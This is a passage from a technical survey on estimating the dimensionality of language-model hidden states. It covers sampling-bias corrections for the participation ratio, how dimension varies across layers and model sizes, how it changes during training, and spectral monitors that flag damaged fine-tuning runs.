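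$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}{\left(\sum_i K_{ii}\right)^2} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2$$

This is the average squared similarity between two hidden states picked at random, where we may pick the same one twice. With unlimited text, we would essentially never pick the same one twice. In a sample of $N$ hidden states, we do so with probability $1/N$, and since a hidden state's similarity to itself is 1, these self-pairs add $1/N$ to the average.

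The term for the number of neurons has the same origin. Squaring $K_{ij}$ gives a sum over pairs of coordinates, and one in every $Q$ pairs matches a coordinate with itself. These pairs add $1/Q$.

The neurons term matters most in neuroscience, where researchers record a small fraction of the cells in a brain region but want to estimate the dimension of the whole region. In a language model, we can read every coordinate of a layer, so the last two terms of the law combine into the inverse of the layer's own participation ratio, leaving $1/N$ as the only error. The pure noise example fits this, since $1/8{,}192 + 1/4{,}096 \approx 1/2{,}731$.

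The size of the error depends on how the true dimension compares with the number of samples, not on the layer's width. With 200 hidden states, a true participation ratio of 50 is measured as 40 and a true value of 500 is measured as 143, so a tenfold difference between layers appears less than fourfold. For the $1/i$ spectrum over 4,096 directions, a few thousand hidden states are enough to measure the participation ratio of 48 well. RankMe is much harder to estimate for this spectrum because its true value is 3,140, and a sample of 1,000 hidden states cannot give a value above 1,000.

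Hidden states of unequal length make the bias worse. Chun and colleagues show that the samples term becomes $1/(N\psi)$, where

$$\psi = \frac{\left(\text{mean squared length}\right)^2}{\text{mean of (squared length)}^2}$$

Suppose that one hidden state in ten has length 3 and the others have length 1. The mean squared length is 1.8 and the mean fourth power of the length is 9, so $\psi = 1.8^2/9 = 0.36$, and 8,192 hidden states count as only about 2,950 of equal length. Dividing each hidden state by its length makes $\psi$ equal to 1.

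### Correcting the bias

The bias comes from pairing hidden states with themselves, so leaving those pairs out corrects it. Suppose 200 hidden states of equal length have an average squared similarity of 0.0249 over all 40,000 ordered pairs, which gives a participation ratio of 40.2. The squared similarities sum to 996, of which the 200 self-pairs contribute 200. The other 39,800 pairs contribute 796, an average of 0.02, so the corrected participation ratio is 50.

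The full method of Chun and colleagues does this for the numerator and the denominator separately, and for coordinates as well as hidden states. Centring, which subtracts the mean, brings in further hidden states, so some terms involve four at once, and the method averages only over cases where all four are different. A computer can sum over those cases without listing them by taking the ordinary sum and subtracting the terms in which indices coincide. The running time therefore grows with the size of the data as it does for the uncorrected formula.

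The numerator and the denominator are each unbiased, but their ratio has a bias, which is usually small. The ratio also has random scatter, which generally grows in proportion to the dimension and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples.

Chun and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a true dimension of 50. They first varied the number of samples with neurons fixed at 100, then varied the number of neurons with samples fixed at 200. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range, with a slight bias when there were very few samples or neurons. By the bias law, the uncorrected estimate for 200 samples and 100 neurons is only about 29. The noise variance was 0.2, compared with a signal variance of 50 in each entry, so this tested the correction for sampling error much more than for noise.

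The corrections were also tested on Llama 3, with a layer width of 4,096, using the hidden state of the last token in each sentence. The data comprised 483 sentences in each of nine languages, including English, French, Kazakh and Greek. The participation ratio of the final layer was computed from random subsets of the sentences. Correcting for the limited number of sentences made the estimate nearly independent of subset size. Correcting only for the number of coordinates made almost no difference, as expected when every coordinate is available. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the uncorrected estimates were far too low at every layer but still rose and fell across layers in roughly the right pattern.

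The true dimension of Llama 3's hidden states is unknown, so the second test can show that the estimate is stable but can't confirm that it is right. Using one token per sentence also avoided the problem of correlated tokens. The result describes tokens at the ends of translated sentences, and tokens in the middle of a document could have a different dimension.

The correction is unnecessary if the only aim is to compare samples of equal size. Ettori's EigenTrack computes statistics of the spectrum over a sliding window of about 30 tokens, far fewer than the number of coordinates. Sampling error distorts every window's spectrum, but to a similar degree. On a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, EigenTrack detected false answers with an AUROC of 0.894, which is the chance that it scored a randomly chosen false answer above a randomly chosen correct one.

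### Split-half checks

Another way to deal with sampling error is to split the data in two and trust only what both halves share.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) applies this to the participation ratio. Each row of its data is a hidden state averaged over many contexts in which the same token appears. Some variation from those contexts remains in the average and adds a little variance in every direction. If 50 directions have a true variance of 1 and this noise adds 0.1 to each of 4,096 directions, the participation ratio rises from 50 to about 2,090. Having few rows biases the ratio in the opposite direction, so the two errors can partly cancel.

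The remedy is to average each token over two separate sets of contexts, giving two matrices $A$ and $B$ with the same rows. After centring, one computes the covariance between the halves instead of within one of them:

$$C = \frac{1}{2N}\left(A^\top B + B^\top A\right)$$

The leftover noise in $A$ is independent of the leftover noise in $B$, so it averages out of the products, while the part that depends on the token remains. Some eigenvalues of $C$ can come out slightly negative, even though a true variance cannot be. The method does not remove the bias from having few rows, so it complements Chun and colleagues' correction.

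Splitting the data can also show whether the principal directions are reliable. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) split 400 prompts into two halves for each of three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, then computed the top 128 directions in each half. These directions came from the covariance of loss gradients, which measure how the prediction error responds to small changes in a hidden state, not from the covariance of the hidden states.

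In every model, the top 128 directions from one half of the prompts accounted for about 99% of the variation in that half but only 5% to 7% of the variation in the other. A random set of 128 directions would account for about 3%, so the subspaces depended almost entirely on the particular prompts.

The 99% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a covariance matrix from 200 prompts has at most 200 nonzero eigenvalues, so the top 128 must hold at least 64% of the variance. Bell measured six smaller models with 2,000 prompts each, and the top 128 directions held only 53% to 67%. Variance may really be more concentrated in the larger models, but the tenfold difference in sample size could explain much of the gap. Bell recommends using far more prompts than the model has coordinates before relying on a fixed set of directions.

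Hidden states may be more stable than gradients because their leading eigenvalues are often much larger than the rest. This is worth testing with the same check. A linear probe can also overfit a small sample.

### Where the noise model fails

The Marchenko-Pastur law rests on assumptions that do not hold for language models. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) states the law for matrices whose entries are independent and identically distributed with a finite fourth moment, which rules out the heaviest tails. The fit can vary greatly within one network. In the weight matrices of an image model, the paper found one layer with 99.7% of the spectrum inside the noise range and another with 73%.

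Hidden states from one document are correlated because the tokens share a topic and context. If every hidden state occurred four times, a sample of 8,192 would contain only 2,048 different ones. The upper edge of the noise would be at 5.8 instead of 2.9, and anyone who computed the edge from the token count would mistake noise eigenvalues between 2.9 and 5.8 for spikes. Real correlation is less extreme than exact repetition, but it also reduces the effective sample size.

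A finite vocabulary causes a related problem. Seddik studies a simplified model in which each token has a fixed random vector, and each text is a weighted average of these vectors. The noise no longer follows the Marchenko-Pastur law, and the signal has to pass a second threshold that does not depend on the number of texts. With a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000, the signal's variance must exceed about 21% of the noise variance even with unlimited text. In the deeper layers of a trained transformer, the same token gets a different hidden state in each context, so it is unclear how much this second threshold applies there.

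When the data are heavy-tailed, a single token can create a spike. In the example with 8,192 hidden states, one state ten times as long as the rest produces an eigenvalue of about 50 by itself, far above the edge at 2.9. Massive activations have this effect, and more text does not help if the same kind of token keeps appearing.

The background variance also differs between directions. Suppose that half of the 4,096 directions have a true variance of 1.8 and the other half 0.2. The average is still 1, which would put the edge at 2.9. But the 2,048 stronger directions alone would produce measured eigenvalues of up to $1.8\,(1+\sqrt{0.25})^2$, or 4.05, and the weaker ones raise this to about 4.1. Eigenvalues between 2.9 and 4.1 would look like spikes although no single direction stands out. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) uses a more general result by Silverstein and Choi, which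 gives the edge as the solution of an equation involving all the background variances. This works if those variances are known, but when a spectrum falls smoothly as a power law, it is not obvious where the background begins.

The word "noise" is misleading for hidden states. Apart from small numerical differences, a language model computes the same hidden state every time it processes the same text, so the weak directions do not contain measurement error as brain recordings do. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026) uses a noise edge to sort the directions of a training update, but cautions that the edge does not separate signal from noise exactly or justify discarding what lies below it. The same caution applies to hidden states. An eigenvalue inside the noise range means that the sample is too small to pick out that direction by its variance, but the direction may still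 matter to the model's computation.

### Reporting a trustworthy figure

These steps address the errors above, roughly in the order in which a researcher would meet them.

1. State what counts as one sample, and give the number of documents as well as the number of tokens. Taking one token from each of many documents is better than taking every token from a few. Remove exact duplicates.

2. Give the formula, the centring and any normalisation. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), for example, reports smaller values without centring.

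3. Compare the measured participation ratio with the number of samples. For independent hidden states of equal length, the true value is the measured value divided by $1 - \text{measured}/N$. If the measured value is a tenth of $N$, the true one is about 11% higher. If it is half of $N$, the true one is twice as high.

4. Repeat the measurement on half of the documents. The inverse of the participation ratio should rise by $1/N$, where $N$ is the full number of samples. A larger rise means that correlation or unequal lengths have reduced the effective sample size. Report the corrected estimate of Chun and colleagues alongside the raw one.

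5. Before making a claim about particular directions, find them in one half of the documents and measure how much variance they hold in the other. Compare the result with $k/d$, the share that $k$ random directions would hold.

6. To judge whether an eigenvalue stands out, shuffle the values within each column and recompute the spectrum. This breaks the links between coordinates but keeps their unequal variances and heavy tails, so it is a more realistic baseline than the Marchenko-Pastur edge. It also breaks the links between neighbouring tokens, which is another reason to take few tokens from each document.

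7. For a power-law exponent, give the range of eigenvalues in the fit and the uncertainty. *Bayesian interpolation for power laws in neural data analysis* (2022) warns that noise or too short a range can produce a wrong exponent, or make a spectrum look like a power law when it is not. For recordings of brain responses to natural images, the exponents from different models and assumptions varied too much to settle whether the true value was above a theoretical bound.

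## Measured dimension across layers and model sizes

In trained language models, widening a layer mostly adds directions with little variance, though the evidence for this comes mainly from one study of small models. Several groups have found that the local dimension of hidden states usually peaks in the middle layers. Dimension estimates are rarely comparable between papers because they depend on the measure used, which hidden states are sampled and how many.

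### What extra width adds

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained LLaMA-style models with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters and varied the width of their feed-forward layers from one to eight times that of the hidden state. They measured the vector inside the feed-forward layer just before its last matrix multiplication, not the hidden state. For each layer, they computed the centred covariance over all tokens in a training minibatch, then took the median across layers. Their "hard rank" is the participation ratio and their "soft rank" is the effective rank.

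The table gives their results for the 250-million-parameter model. Perplexity measures prediction error. A value of 25 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens.

| Feed-forward width | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 20 | 221 | 26.7 |
| 2,048 | 26 | 514 | 24.5 |
| 3,072 | 29 | 717 | 23.3 |
| 4,608 | 23 | 764 | 22.5 |

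At the largest width, 6,144, the participation ratio was 80 and the effective rank was 1,777. An eightfold increase in width raised the effective rank eightfold but the participation ratio only fourfold.

Jha and Reagen fit both counts with power laws, in which a count grows as the width raised to some exponent. A count with an exponent of 1 grows in proportion to width, while at an exponent of 0.5, doubling the width increases the count by 41%. For the three model sizes, the exponents were 0.88, 1.07 and 0.87 for the effective rank, and 0.45, 0.60 and 0.41 for the participation ratio.

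The exponents for the participation ratio have wide margins of error (0.78, 0.41 and 0.67), so none of the three fits rules out growth in proportion to width. Comparing the two counts within each model gives firmer evidence. In all three model sizes, the effective rank was about 10 times the participation ratio at the smallest width and 21 to 24 times at the largest.

Some of this gap would appear in any spectrum with a long tail. In the earlier example with eigenvalues of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, increasing the number of directions from 4,096 to 8,192 raised the effective rank by 52% and the participation ratio by 16%, although every new direction was weaker than all the old ones. The effective rank of the trained models grew by more than 52%, which suggests their spectra have a flatter tail than the example.

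A single power-law exponent can describe the leading directions reasonably well and still greatly understate the variance in the tail. Jha and Reagen report that eigenvalues in models such as LLaMA typically fall as a power law with an exponent of about 1.1 to 1.3. An exponent of exactly 1.1 over 3,072 directions would give a participation ratio of 25 and an effective rank of about 190. The 250-million-parameter model had a similar participation ratio at that width, 29, but its effective rank was 717.

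The extra width isn't necessarily wasted, although Jha and Reagen argue that returns diminish once the feed-forward layer is about three or four times as wide as the hidden state. In their smallest model, perplexity fell from 38.6 to 31.1 as the width grew from 512 to 3,072, but the participation ratio was 11 at both widths and so didn't reflect the improvement. Widening a layer also adds parameters, so we can't credit the weak directions alone with the lower perplexity.

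### Larger models

Szatkowski and colleagues measured effective rank as a fraction of width in the feed-forward layers of Gemma 3 and LLaMA models, using text from a commonsense reasoning test. The fraction was smaller in larger models. This seems to conflict with Jha and Reagen's finding that effective rank stayed at about 29% of width from the narrowest to the widest version of their largest model.

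The two results may not conflict, because Szatkowski and colleagues computed the rank separately for each batch, so it could not exceed the number of tokens in a batch. If each batch had 4,096 tokens, for example, the rank could be at most 59% of the feed-forward width in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model (width 6,912) and 19% in the 27-billion-parameter model (width 21,504). A fixed batch size could therefore by itself make this percentage fall as model size increases.

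Their other test does not have this problem. They set the smallest entries of the feed-forward vector to zero and found the largest share they could remove while keeping at least 99% of the model's accuracy. This share rose from 50% in the smallest Gemma model to 74% in the largest. The trend was less regular in the Qwen2.5 family, where the share was 71% at 3 billion parameters but 66% at 32 billion. The test supports the idea that larger models are more redundant, but it does not confirm the decline in effective rank because it counts coordinates rather than directions.

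### The peak in the middle layers

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, 2024) measured local dimension in five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, each with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They took the hidden state of the last token in each 20-token passage, using five sets of 10,000 passages from each of three text collections. Their estimator, GRIDE, extends the two-neighbour method by comparing the distances to the $k$-th and $2k$-th nearest neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise at very short distances.

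The estimated dimensions were in the tens at most. In four of the models, the dimension began to rise around layer 6 or 7, and the peak was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models also had another, usually smaller, peak near the last layer.

Later work found the middle peak with other estimators and texts. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) used the original two-neighbour method on five sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each 100 words long. Intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers of every model tested, and peaked again later in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen.

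*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) studied 28 open models on multiple-choice questions and simple generated tasks. Local dimension was mostly between 5 and 37, compared with widths of 768 to 4,096. It clearly rose and then fell across layers in the output of the feed-forward step, which each layer adds to the hidden state. The changes were smoother in the hidden states themselves.

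### What accompanies the peak

The peak depends on meaningful text. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, which keeps their frequencies but destroys the grammar, local dimension stayed low at every layer. The peak is also absent from untrained models.

Around the peak, hidden states start to reflect more abstract properties of the text. Passages that are nearest neighbours there are often far apart in the first layer. Classifiers trained on hidden states begin to recognise syntax and meaning reasonably well, and linear classifiers for film reviews and toxic comments start to work. Different models also organise passages similarly at their peaks. Among the five models, those with an earlier peak predicted text better, but five is a small sample for a correlation.

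Joshi and colleagues connect the peak in dimension to the point where a model's answer is determined. They computed next-token scores at each layer by multiplying its hidden state by the matrix normally applied only to the final one. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy rose most sharply just after the peak. They report a correlation and do not claim that the change in dimension causes the answer to be determined.

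The peak also comes before the layers that best predict human brain activity. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) found this using hidden states from image captions. These results make it plausible that the model has combined the words of a passage into a more abstract representation by then, but no one has shown that this requires a high dimension.

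### A peak across prompts, a valley within them

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report the opposite profile. In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, the entropy of the spectrum fell sharply in the middle layers and recovered near the end. They ran 7,500 mathematics problems through each model, but computed a separate spectrum for each problem's tokens, without centring.

All of those spectra include the starting token, whose massive activation in the middle layers dominates the variance. Cheng and colleagues used only the last token of each passage, which excludes the starting token. The valley comes from comparing the tokens within one prompt, and the peak from comparing the last tokens of thousands of prompts.

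The choice between a local and a linear measure does not explain the disagreement. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) examined the last-token representations of 10,000 Wikipedia passages in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The entropy of the eigenvalues, a linear measure, rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much like the local dimension.

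### Does the dimension really rise?

Schulte and Rügamer also prove that the true local dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next. Suppose a layer stretches the distance between any two points by at most a factor of $L$, as is true of almost all network layers. Every point within $r/L$ of an input $x$ then ends up within $r$ of the corresponding output $y$, so a ball of radius $r$ around $y$ contains at least as much of the data as a ball of radius $r/L$ around $x$.

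If the data have dimension $m$ near a point, the share of the data inside a small ball of radius $r$ around that point shrinks as $r^m$. If the dimension were higher at $y$ than at $x$, the share around $y$ would shrink faster, and for small enough $r$ the ball around $y$ would contain less data than the ball around $x$. This contradicts the previous step. Strictly speaking, a language model's hidden states have dimension zero at every layer, because the possible token sequences are countable and any countable set of points has dimension zero.

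The estimates rise because they depend on ratios of distances, and the ratio of a larger distance to a smaller one falls when both grow by the same amount. Suppose the nearest neighbour is typically at a distance of 10 and the second-nearest at 10.7. The two-neighbour formula gives a dimension of $\ln 2/\ln 1.07 \approx 10$. If both neighbours move 10 units further away, the ratio falls to 1.035 and the estimate doubles to about 20. Schulte and Rügamer found this pattern in the early layers, where near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts.

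The theorem applies as distances approach zero, and the distances in a sample of 10,000 passages never get close to that limit. The peak is still a reproducible fact about how passages spread out at the sampled distances, but it isn't the number of independent properties that a layer represents.

### Why 20 and several hundred can both be right

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that local dimension, measured with the two-neighbour method, peaks at 19 to 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048. Global counts of dimensions can be much larger. Wang's effective rank for a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, whose width is 1,024, was 309 after normalising each hidden state.

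These figures can both be right because a curved surface can have few local dimensions and still extend across hundreds of linear ones, as the closed loop in 100 dimensions did. Jazayeri and Ostojic call the local count intrinsic dimensionality and the global one embedding dimensionality. The samples also differ, since many global figures use every token in a text while most local ones use only the last.

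The local estimates are also probably too low. They rely on the data being spread evenly around each point out to its neighbours, which requires the neighbours to be close. In 20 dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes about a million ($2^{20}$) times as many samples. Schulte and Rügamer tested the estimators on data of known dimension and found that they fell further short as the true dimension rose. The peak near 20 in all six models could therefore partly reflect a limit of the method, so it is weak evidence that wider models have the same local dimension as narrow ones.

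### Which comparisons hold up

The choice of words can reverse a result even when the model, estimator and sample size stay the same. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared 10,000 hidden states for nouns with 10,000 for prepositions in Qwen3-8B. Nouns had the higher local dimension at nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With 25 words of each type and 400 occurrences per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

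The reversal happens because hidden states for the same word cluster together. Suppose a sample has 100 nouns with 100 occurrences each. The 32nd and 64th nearest neighbours of a hidden state usually come from the same noun in other contexts, so comparing their distances measures how one word varies. The nearest 128 and 256 neighbours must include other nouns, so an estimate from the 128th and 256th distances describes the spread of the vocabulary.

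In this test, the middle peak in Qwen3-8B was fairly stable from the 16th neighbour to the 512th, with few words or many. A sharp late peak appeared only where the estimate was switching from one word to many, and Osman and colleagues consider it an artefact. The late peaks in other studies need the same check before anyone interprets them.

Effective rank also depends on architecture. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters that differed only in how they divided attention into parallel parts, called heads. On 300 texts of about 32,000 tokens, models with fewer, wider heads generally had a higher effective rank in the intermediate layers. The models' pretraining losses were almost the same, but those with wider heads were better at finding information in long texts. A difference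 in effective rank between two model families may therefore have nothing to do with size.

The most reliable comparisons are between layers of one model, using the same text and measure. Jha and Reagen's width experiment is also fairly sound, because they held the architecture and training data fixed. Estimating from a batch of 8,000 independent tokens would lower a participation ratio of 80 by only 1%. It would lower the effective rank more, especially in the widest layers, so a small sample would understate growth in the tail. Differences between model families in effective rank as a fraction of width, or in local dimension around 20, are much less trustworthy.

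Measurements also quickly become scarce as models get larger. The largest model in the width experiment has 250 million parameters, and Osman and colleagues' largest has 12 billion. The largest model with a published spectral measurement appears to be OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied. They measured entropy within single prompts, which depends heavily on the starting token and so provides little information about how many directions distinguish one text from another.

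## How dimension changes during training, and whether it warns of damage

In the two model families researchers have followed most closely, the effective rank of hidden states falls, rises and falls again during pretraining. Both fine-tuning and damage can raise or lower it. In one controlled test, a monitor based on the spectrum detected every damaged run, but the loss on held-out text signaled the damage at least as early in eight of nine cases.

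Loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Held-out text is text that developers keep out of training.

### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues measured the spectrum in checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. They used OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 passages of web text through the model and took the last layer's hidden state for the last token of each passage.

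The loss fell almost steadily throughout pretraining, but the effective rank did not.

| Phase | Effective rank | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Falls quickly while the learning rate is still increasing | Produces repetitive text that ignores the context |
| Expansion | Grows two- to threefold | Reproduces the statistics of short phrases in its training data |
| Compression | Falls as variance concentrates in the leading directions | Answers many more factual questions correctly |

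Li and colleagues measured how closely a model follows short phrases by comparing it with a simple lookup method. The method finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data, and predicts whatever usually follows it there. About 89% of these runs were at most five tokens long. The correlation between the model's probabilities and those of the lookup method peaked late in the expansion phase, then levelled off or fell slightly.

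Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly during compression. Li and colleagues attribute this to better use of long contexts, but TriviaQA questions are usually short, so the model may instead have learned more facts. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose during both expansion and compression.

Across the checkpoints of each model, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank (between −0.62 and −0.89). But accuracy also improved during the expansion phase, when effective rank was rising. The relationship therefore changes direction within a single training run, and a low effective rank doesn't necessarily mean the model is good.

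The phases appeared with different sample sizes, passage lengths and text collections, and in intermediate layers as well as the last. But they may not be universal. *NITP* (2026), which proposes a different pretraining objective, reports that under ordinary pretraining the last layer's effective rank fell rapidly and did not recover. It computed the rank from every token in a training batch rather than the last token of each passage, which may explain some of the disagreement. The training data can also change the later phases. In *Logic Before Language*, a model trained on formal derivations before ordinary language had a much lower effective rank in the middle and later stages of pretraining.

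### A proposed cause

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a model simple enough to analyse. Let $F$ be the matrix of hidden states, with one row per input, and let $W$ be the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores. Let $E$ hold the errors, meaning the correct answer (1 for the right token and 0 for the others) minus the predicted probability. With a learning rate of $\eta$, gradient descent changes the two matrices at the rates

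$$\dot F = \eta E W^\top, \qquad \dot W = \eta F^\top E$$

Each matrix changes in proportion to the other. It follows that $F^\top F$ and $WW^\top$ change at the same rate, so if they start out equal, they stay equal. The two matrices then have the same singular values and share directions in the space of hidden states, and each singular value grows as

$$\dot\sigma_i = \eta\, e_i\, \sigma_i$$

where $e_i$ is the amount of remaining error along direction $i$.

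Strong directions therefore grow faster than weak ones, but this alone does not concentrate the variance. If the error is equal along two directions, singular values of 2 and 1 grow to 4 and 2, and the effective rank stays the same. The effective rank falls only if more of the error lies along the stronger direction.

In the simple model, frequent tokens dominate the error at first, so training separates them early. As predictions for these tokens become more confident, the hidden states spread out and the effective rank rises. The model learns rare tokens last. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, it has to reuse existing directions for them, and the leading direction starts to grow faster than the others.

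The compression phase disappeared when all tokens were equally frequent, when the model had three dimensions for four tokens, or when squared error replaced the usual loss. Real language models meet the frequency and size conditions for compression, since their word frequencies are very uneven and their vocabularies are much larger than the width of a layer. However, the simple model is linear and assumes that learning from one input does not affect the others, so it suggests a plausible cause but does not establish it.

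### After pretraining

Tülu 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Preference tuning takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Li and colleagues found that effective rank rose steadily during the first two stages and fell steadily during reinforcement learning.

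The fall in dimension coincided with a narrower range of solutions. On math competition problems, 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning made the model more likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts, but less likely to do so in 256. The training seems to have made common solutions more likely at the expense of rare ones. With one model and one order of training, we can't tell whether the type of reward caused the spectrum to contract.

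Li and colleagues also suggest that the expansion during supervised fine-tuning makes models less robust, but the evidence is weaker. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on one set of dialogues, starting from checkpoints at different stages of pretraining. Later checkpoints fitted those dialogues better but did no better, or slightly worse, on a different set. This shows an effect of longer pretraining but does not isolate the effect of a higher effective rank.

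### Deleting the leading directions

If variance is a good measure of importance, removing the directions with the most variance should do the most harm. Li and colleagues tested this on SciQ by removing the top 10 or 50 principal directions, or keeping only those.

| Model | Unchanged | Without top 10 | Only top 10 | Without top 50 | Only top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.970 | 0.308 |
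| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.906 | 0.327 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.835 | 0.318 |

SciQ has four options per question, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25. With only the top 10 directions, all three models scored below that, while removing those directions made almost no difference.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models need the full spectrum, but a few hundred directions might have been enough. Their test shows only that directions with less variance can carry what the model needs for a task. This matters for monitoring, because a large change in effective rank could come from directions that hardly affect the model's answers.

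### Local dimension during fine-tuning

*Less is More* reports that drops in the mean local dimension tend to accompany better performance, and sometimes precede it. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on a collection of dialogues lowered the local dimension of unseen dialogues from that collection by 1.19 standard deviations. For Wikipedia and Reddit text, the difference was 0.1 or less.

The most useful case was a model that keeps track of what a user wants during a conversation. Its loss on validation data, which developers use to check a model during training, was lowest after 7,500 batches. Many developers would have stopped training there, but accuracy kept improving until roughly 25,000 batches, and the mean local dimension kept falling until about the same point. Developers could detect this fall from the training data alone, without separate labelled data.

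Another experiment trained a tiny transformer to add numbers modulo 197. Every run soon memorised its training examples. Runs trained on at least a quarter of all possible sums later learned to answer the rest, and their local dimension dropped as they began to do so. In runs trained on only 10% or 15% of the sums, local dimension rose and then stayed mostly flat. The drop distinguished the runs that generalised from those that only memorised, but it did not precede the improvement.

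Local dimension can also rise when a model overfits. In a classifier of emotions in dialogue, the dimension fell from 9.94 to 7.25 after one pass through the training data, then climbed to about 8 over the following passes. Validation loss also rose over those later passes, so in this case both measures showed the overfitting.

Local dimension does not follow a dependable rule in larger models. Janapati and Ji (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B on eight tasks, with 15 passes over 1,000 examples. Local dimension sometimes fell at first but generally rose later. The emotion classifier showed a similar pattern, and many passes over a small dataset could explain both. But on MMLU, Llama-3-8B's validation accuracy levelled off while local dimension kept rising, so a rise does not necessarily mean the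 model is getting worse.

### When damage raises the effective rank

Work on image models has led many developers to expect a damaged model's rank to fall. Wang tested this by fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen3-0.6B on instructions and answers for 1,000 steps, using four training regimes with three random seeds each. The table gives averages over the seeds, measured at the last layer after normalising each hidden state. The RankMe column uses centred hidden states.

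| Training regime | Held-out loss | Effective rank | RankMe compared with normal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.53 | 175 | – |
| Only one type of question | 2.59 | 179 | 4 higher |
| Learning rate 15 times as high | 3.15 | 183 | Lower |
| Eight examples, repeated | 4.43 | 329 | 65 higher |

Repeating eight examples did by far the most damage. The resulting model had a perplexity of 84, compared with 13 after normal training. Its effective rank was nearly twice that of the normal run, so a monitor that used high rank as a sign of health would have given this model the best score.

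The rise came from variance moving out of the leading direction, whose share fell from 13% to 9%. Total variance also increased. All the hidden states had the same length after normalisation, so the increase means they pointed in more varied directions. The average cosine similarity between two of them fell from about 0.37 to 0.20.

The high learning rate instead lowered RankMe and the number of directions needed for 95% of the variance. Effective rank rose slightly, but the rise was within the variation between seeds. Whether RankMe rose or fell could also depend on centring. In a second experiment with the same high learning rate, centred RankMe fell for all three seeds, but uncentred RankMe rose for two of them.

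The choice of layer matters as well. Before normalisation, the undamaged model's middle layer already had an effective rank of 1.06, almost the lowest possible value, so a monitor relying on that measure could not have detected a collapse. The same layer's RankMe was 120, which could have risen or fallen.

Other studies confirm that whether dimension rises or falls depends on the kind of training. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports that retraining a language model to forecast time series sharply reduced its effective rank on text, and interprets this as forgetting. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) found a large increase in dimension when they trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, for 260 passes over 2,000 examples. The participation ratio of the last layer rose by about 81, and the loss on held-out text rose sharply.

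However, TinyLlama's writing improved by one measure. When the model always chose the most probable next token, the share of repeated word pairs fell from 59% to 14%. This measures variety rather than accuracy, but it shows that a higher held-out loss does not always mean worse text.

### A monitor that watches both directions

Wang then built a monitor that looks for rises as well as falls. It tracks centred RankMe, effective rank, the number of directions holding 95% of the variance, the average similarity between hidden states, and a measure of how far the spectrum is from flat. At each check, the monitor computes $z_t$, the number of standard deviations by which a measure exceeds its average in healthy runs. It then updates a running total:

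$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

The total triggers an alarm when it passes a threshold. If a measure stays 1.5 standard deviations above its average, the total grows by 1 at each check, so even a modest shift triggers an alarm if it lasts. If the measure returns to its average, the total shrinks by 0.5 at each check until it reaches zero. Each measure also has a second total that uses $-z_t$ to detect falls, so the five measures have ten totals.

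Wang trained the model normally for 300 steps with each of three seeds, then split each run into four branches of 600 steps. One branch continued as before, one used the high learning rate, one repeated eight examples, and one switched to school mathematics problems at eight times the normal learning rate. Wang set the thresholds using the healthy branches of two seeds and tested them on all four branches of the third, then rotated the seeds. This gave nine tests on damaged runs and three on healthy ones. For comparison, Wang used a simple alarm that triggered when the held-out loss rose three standard deviations above its healthy average.

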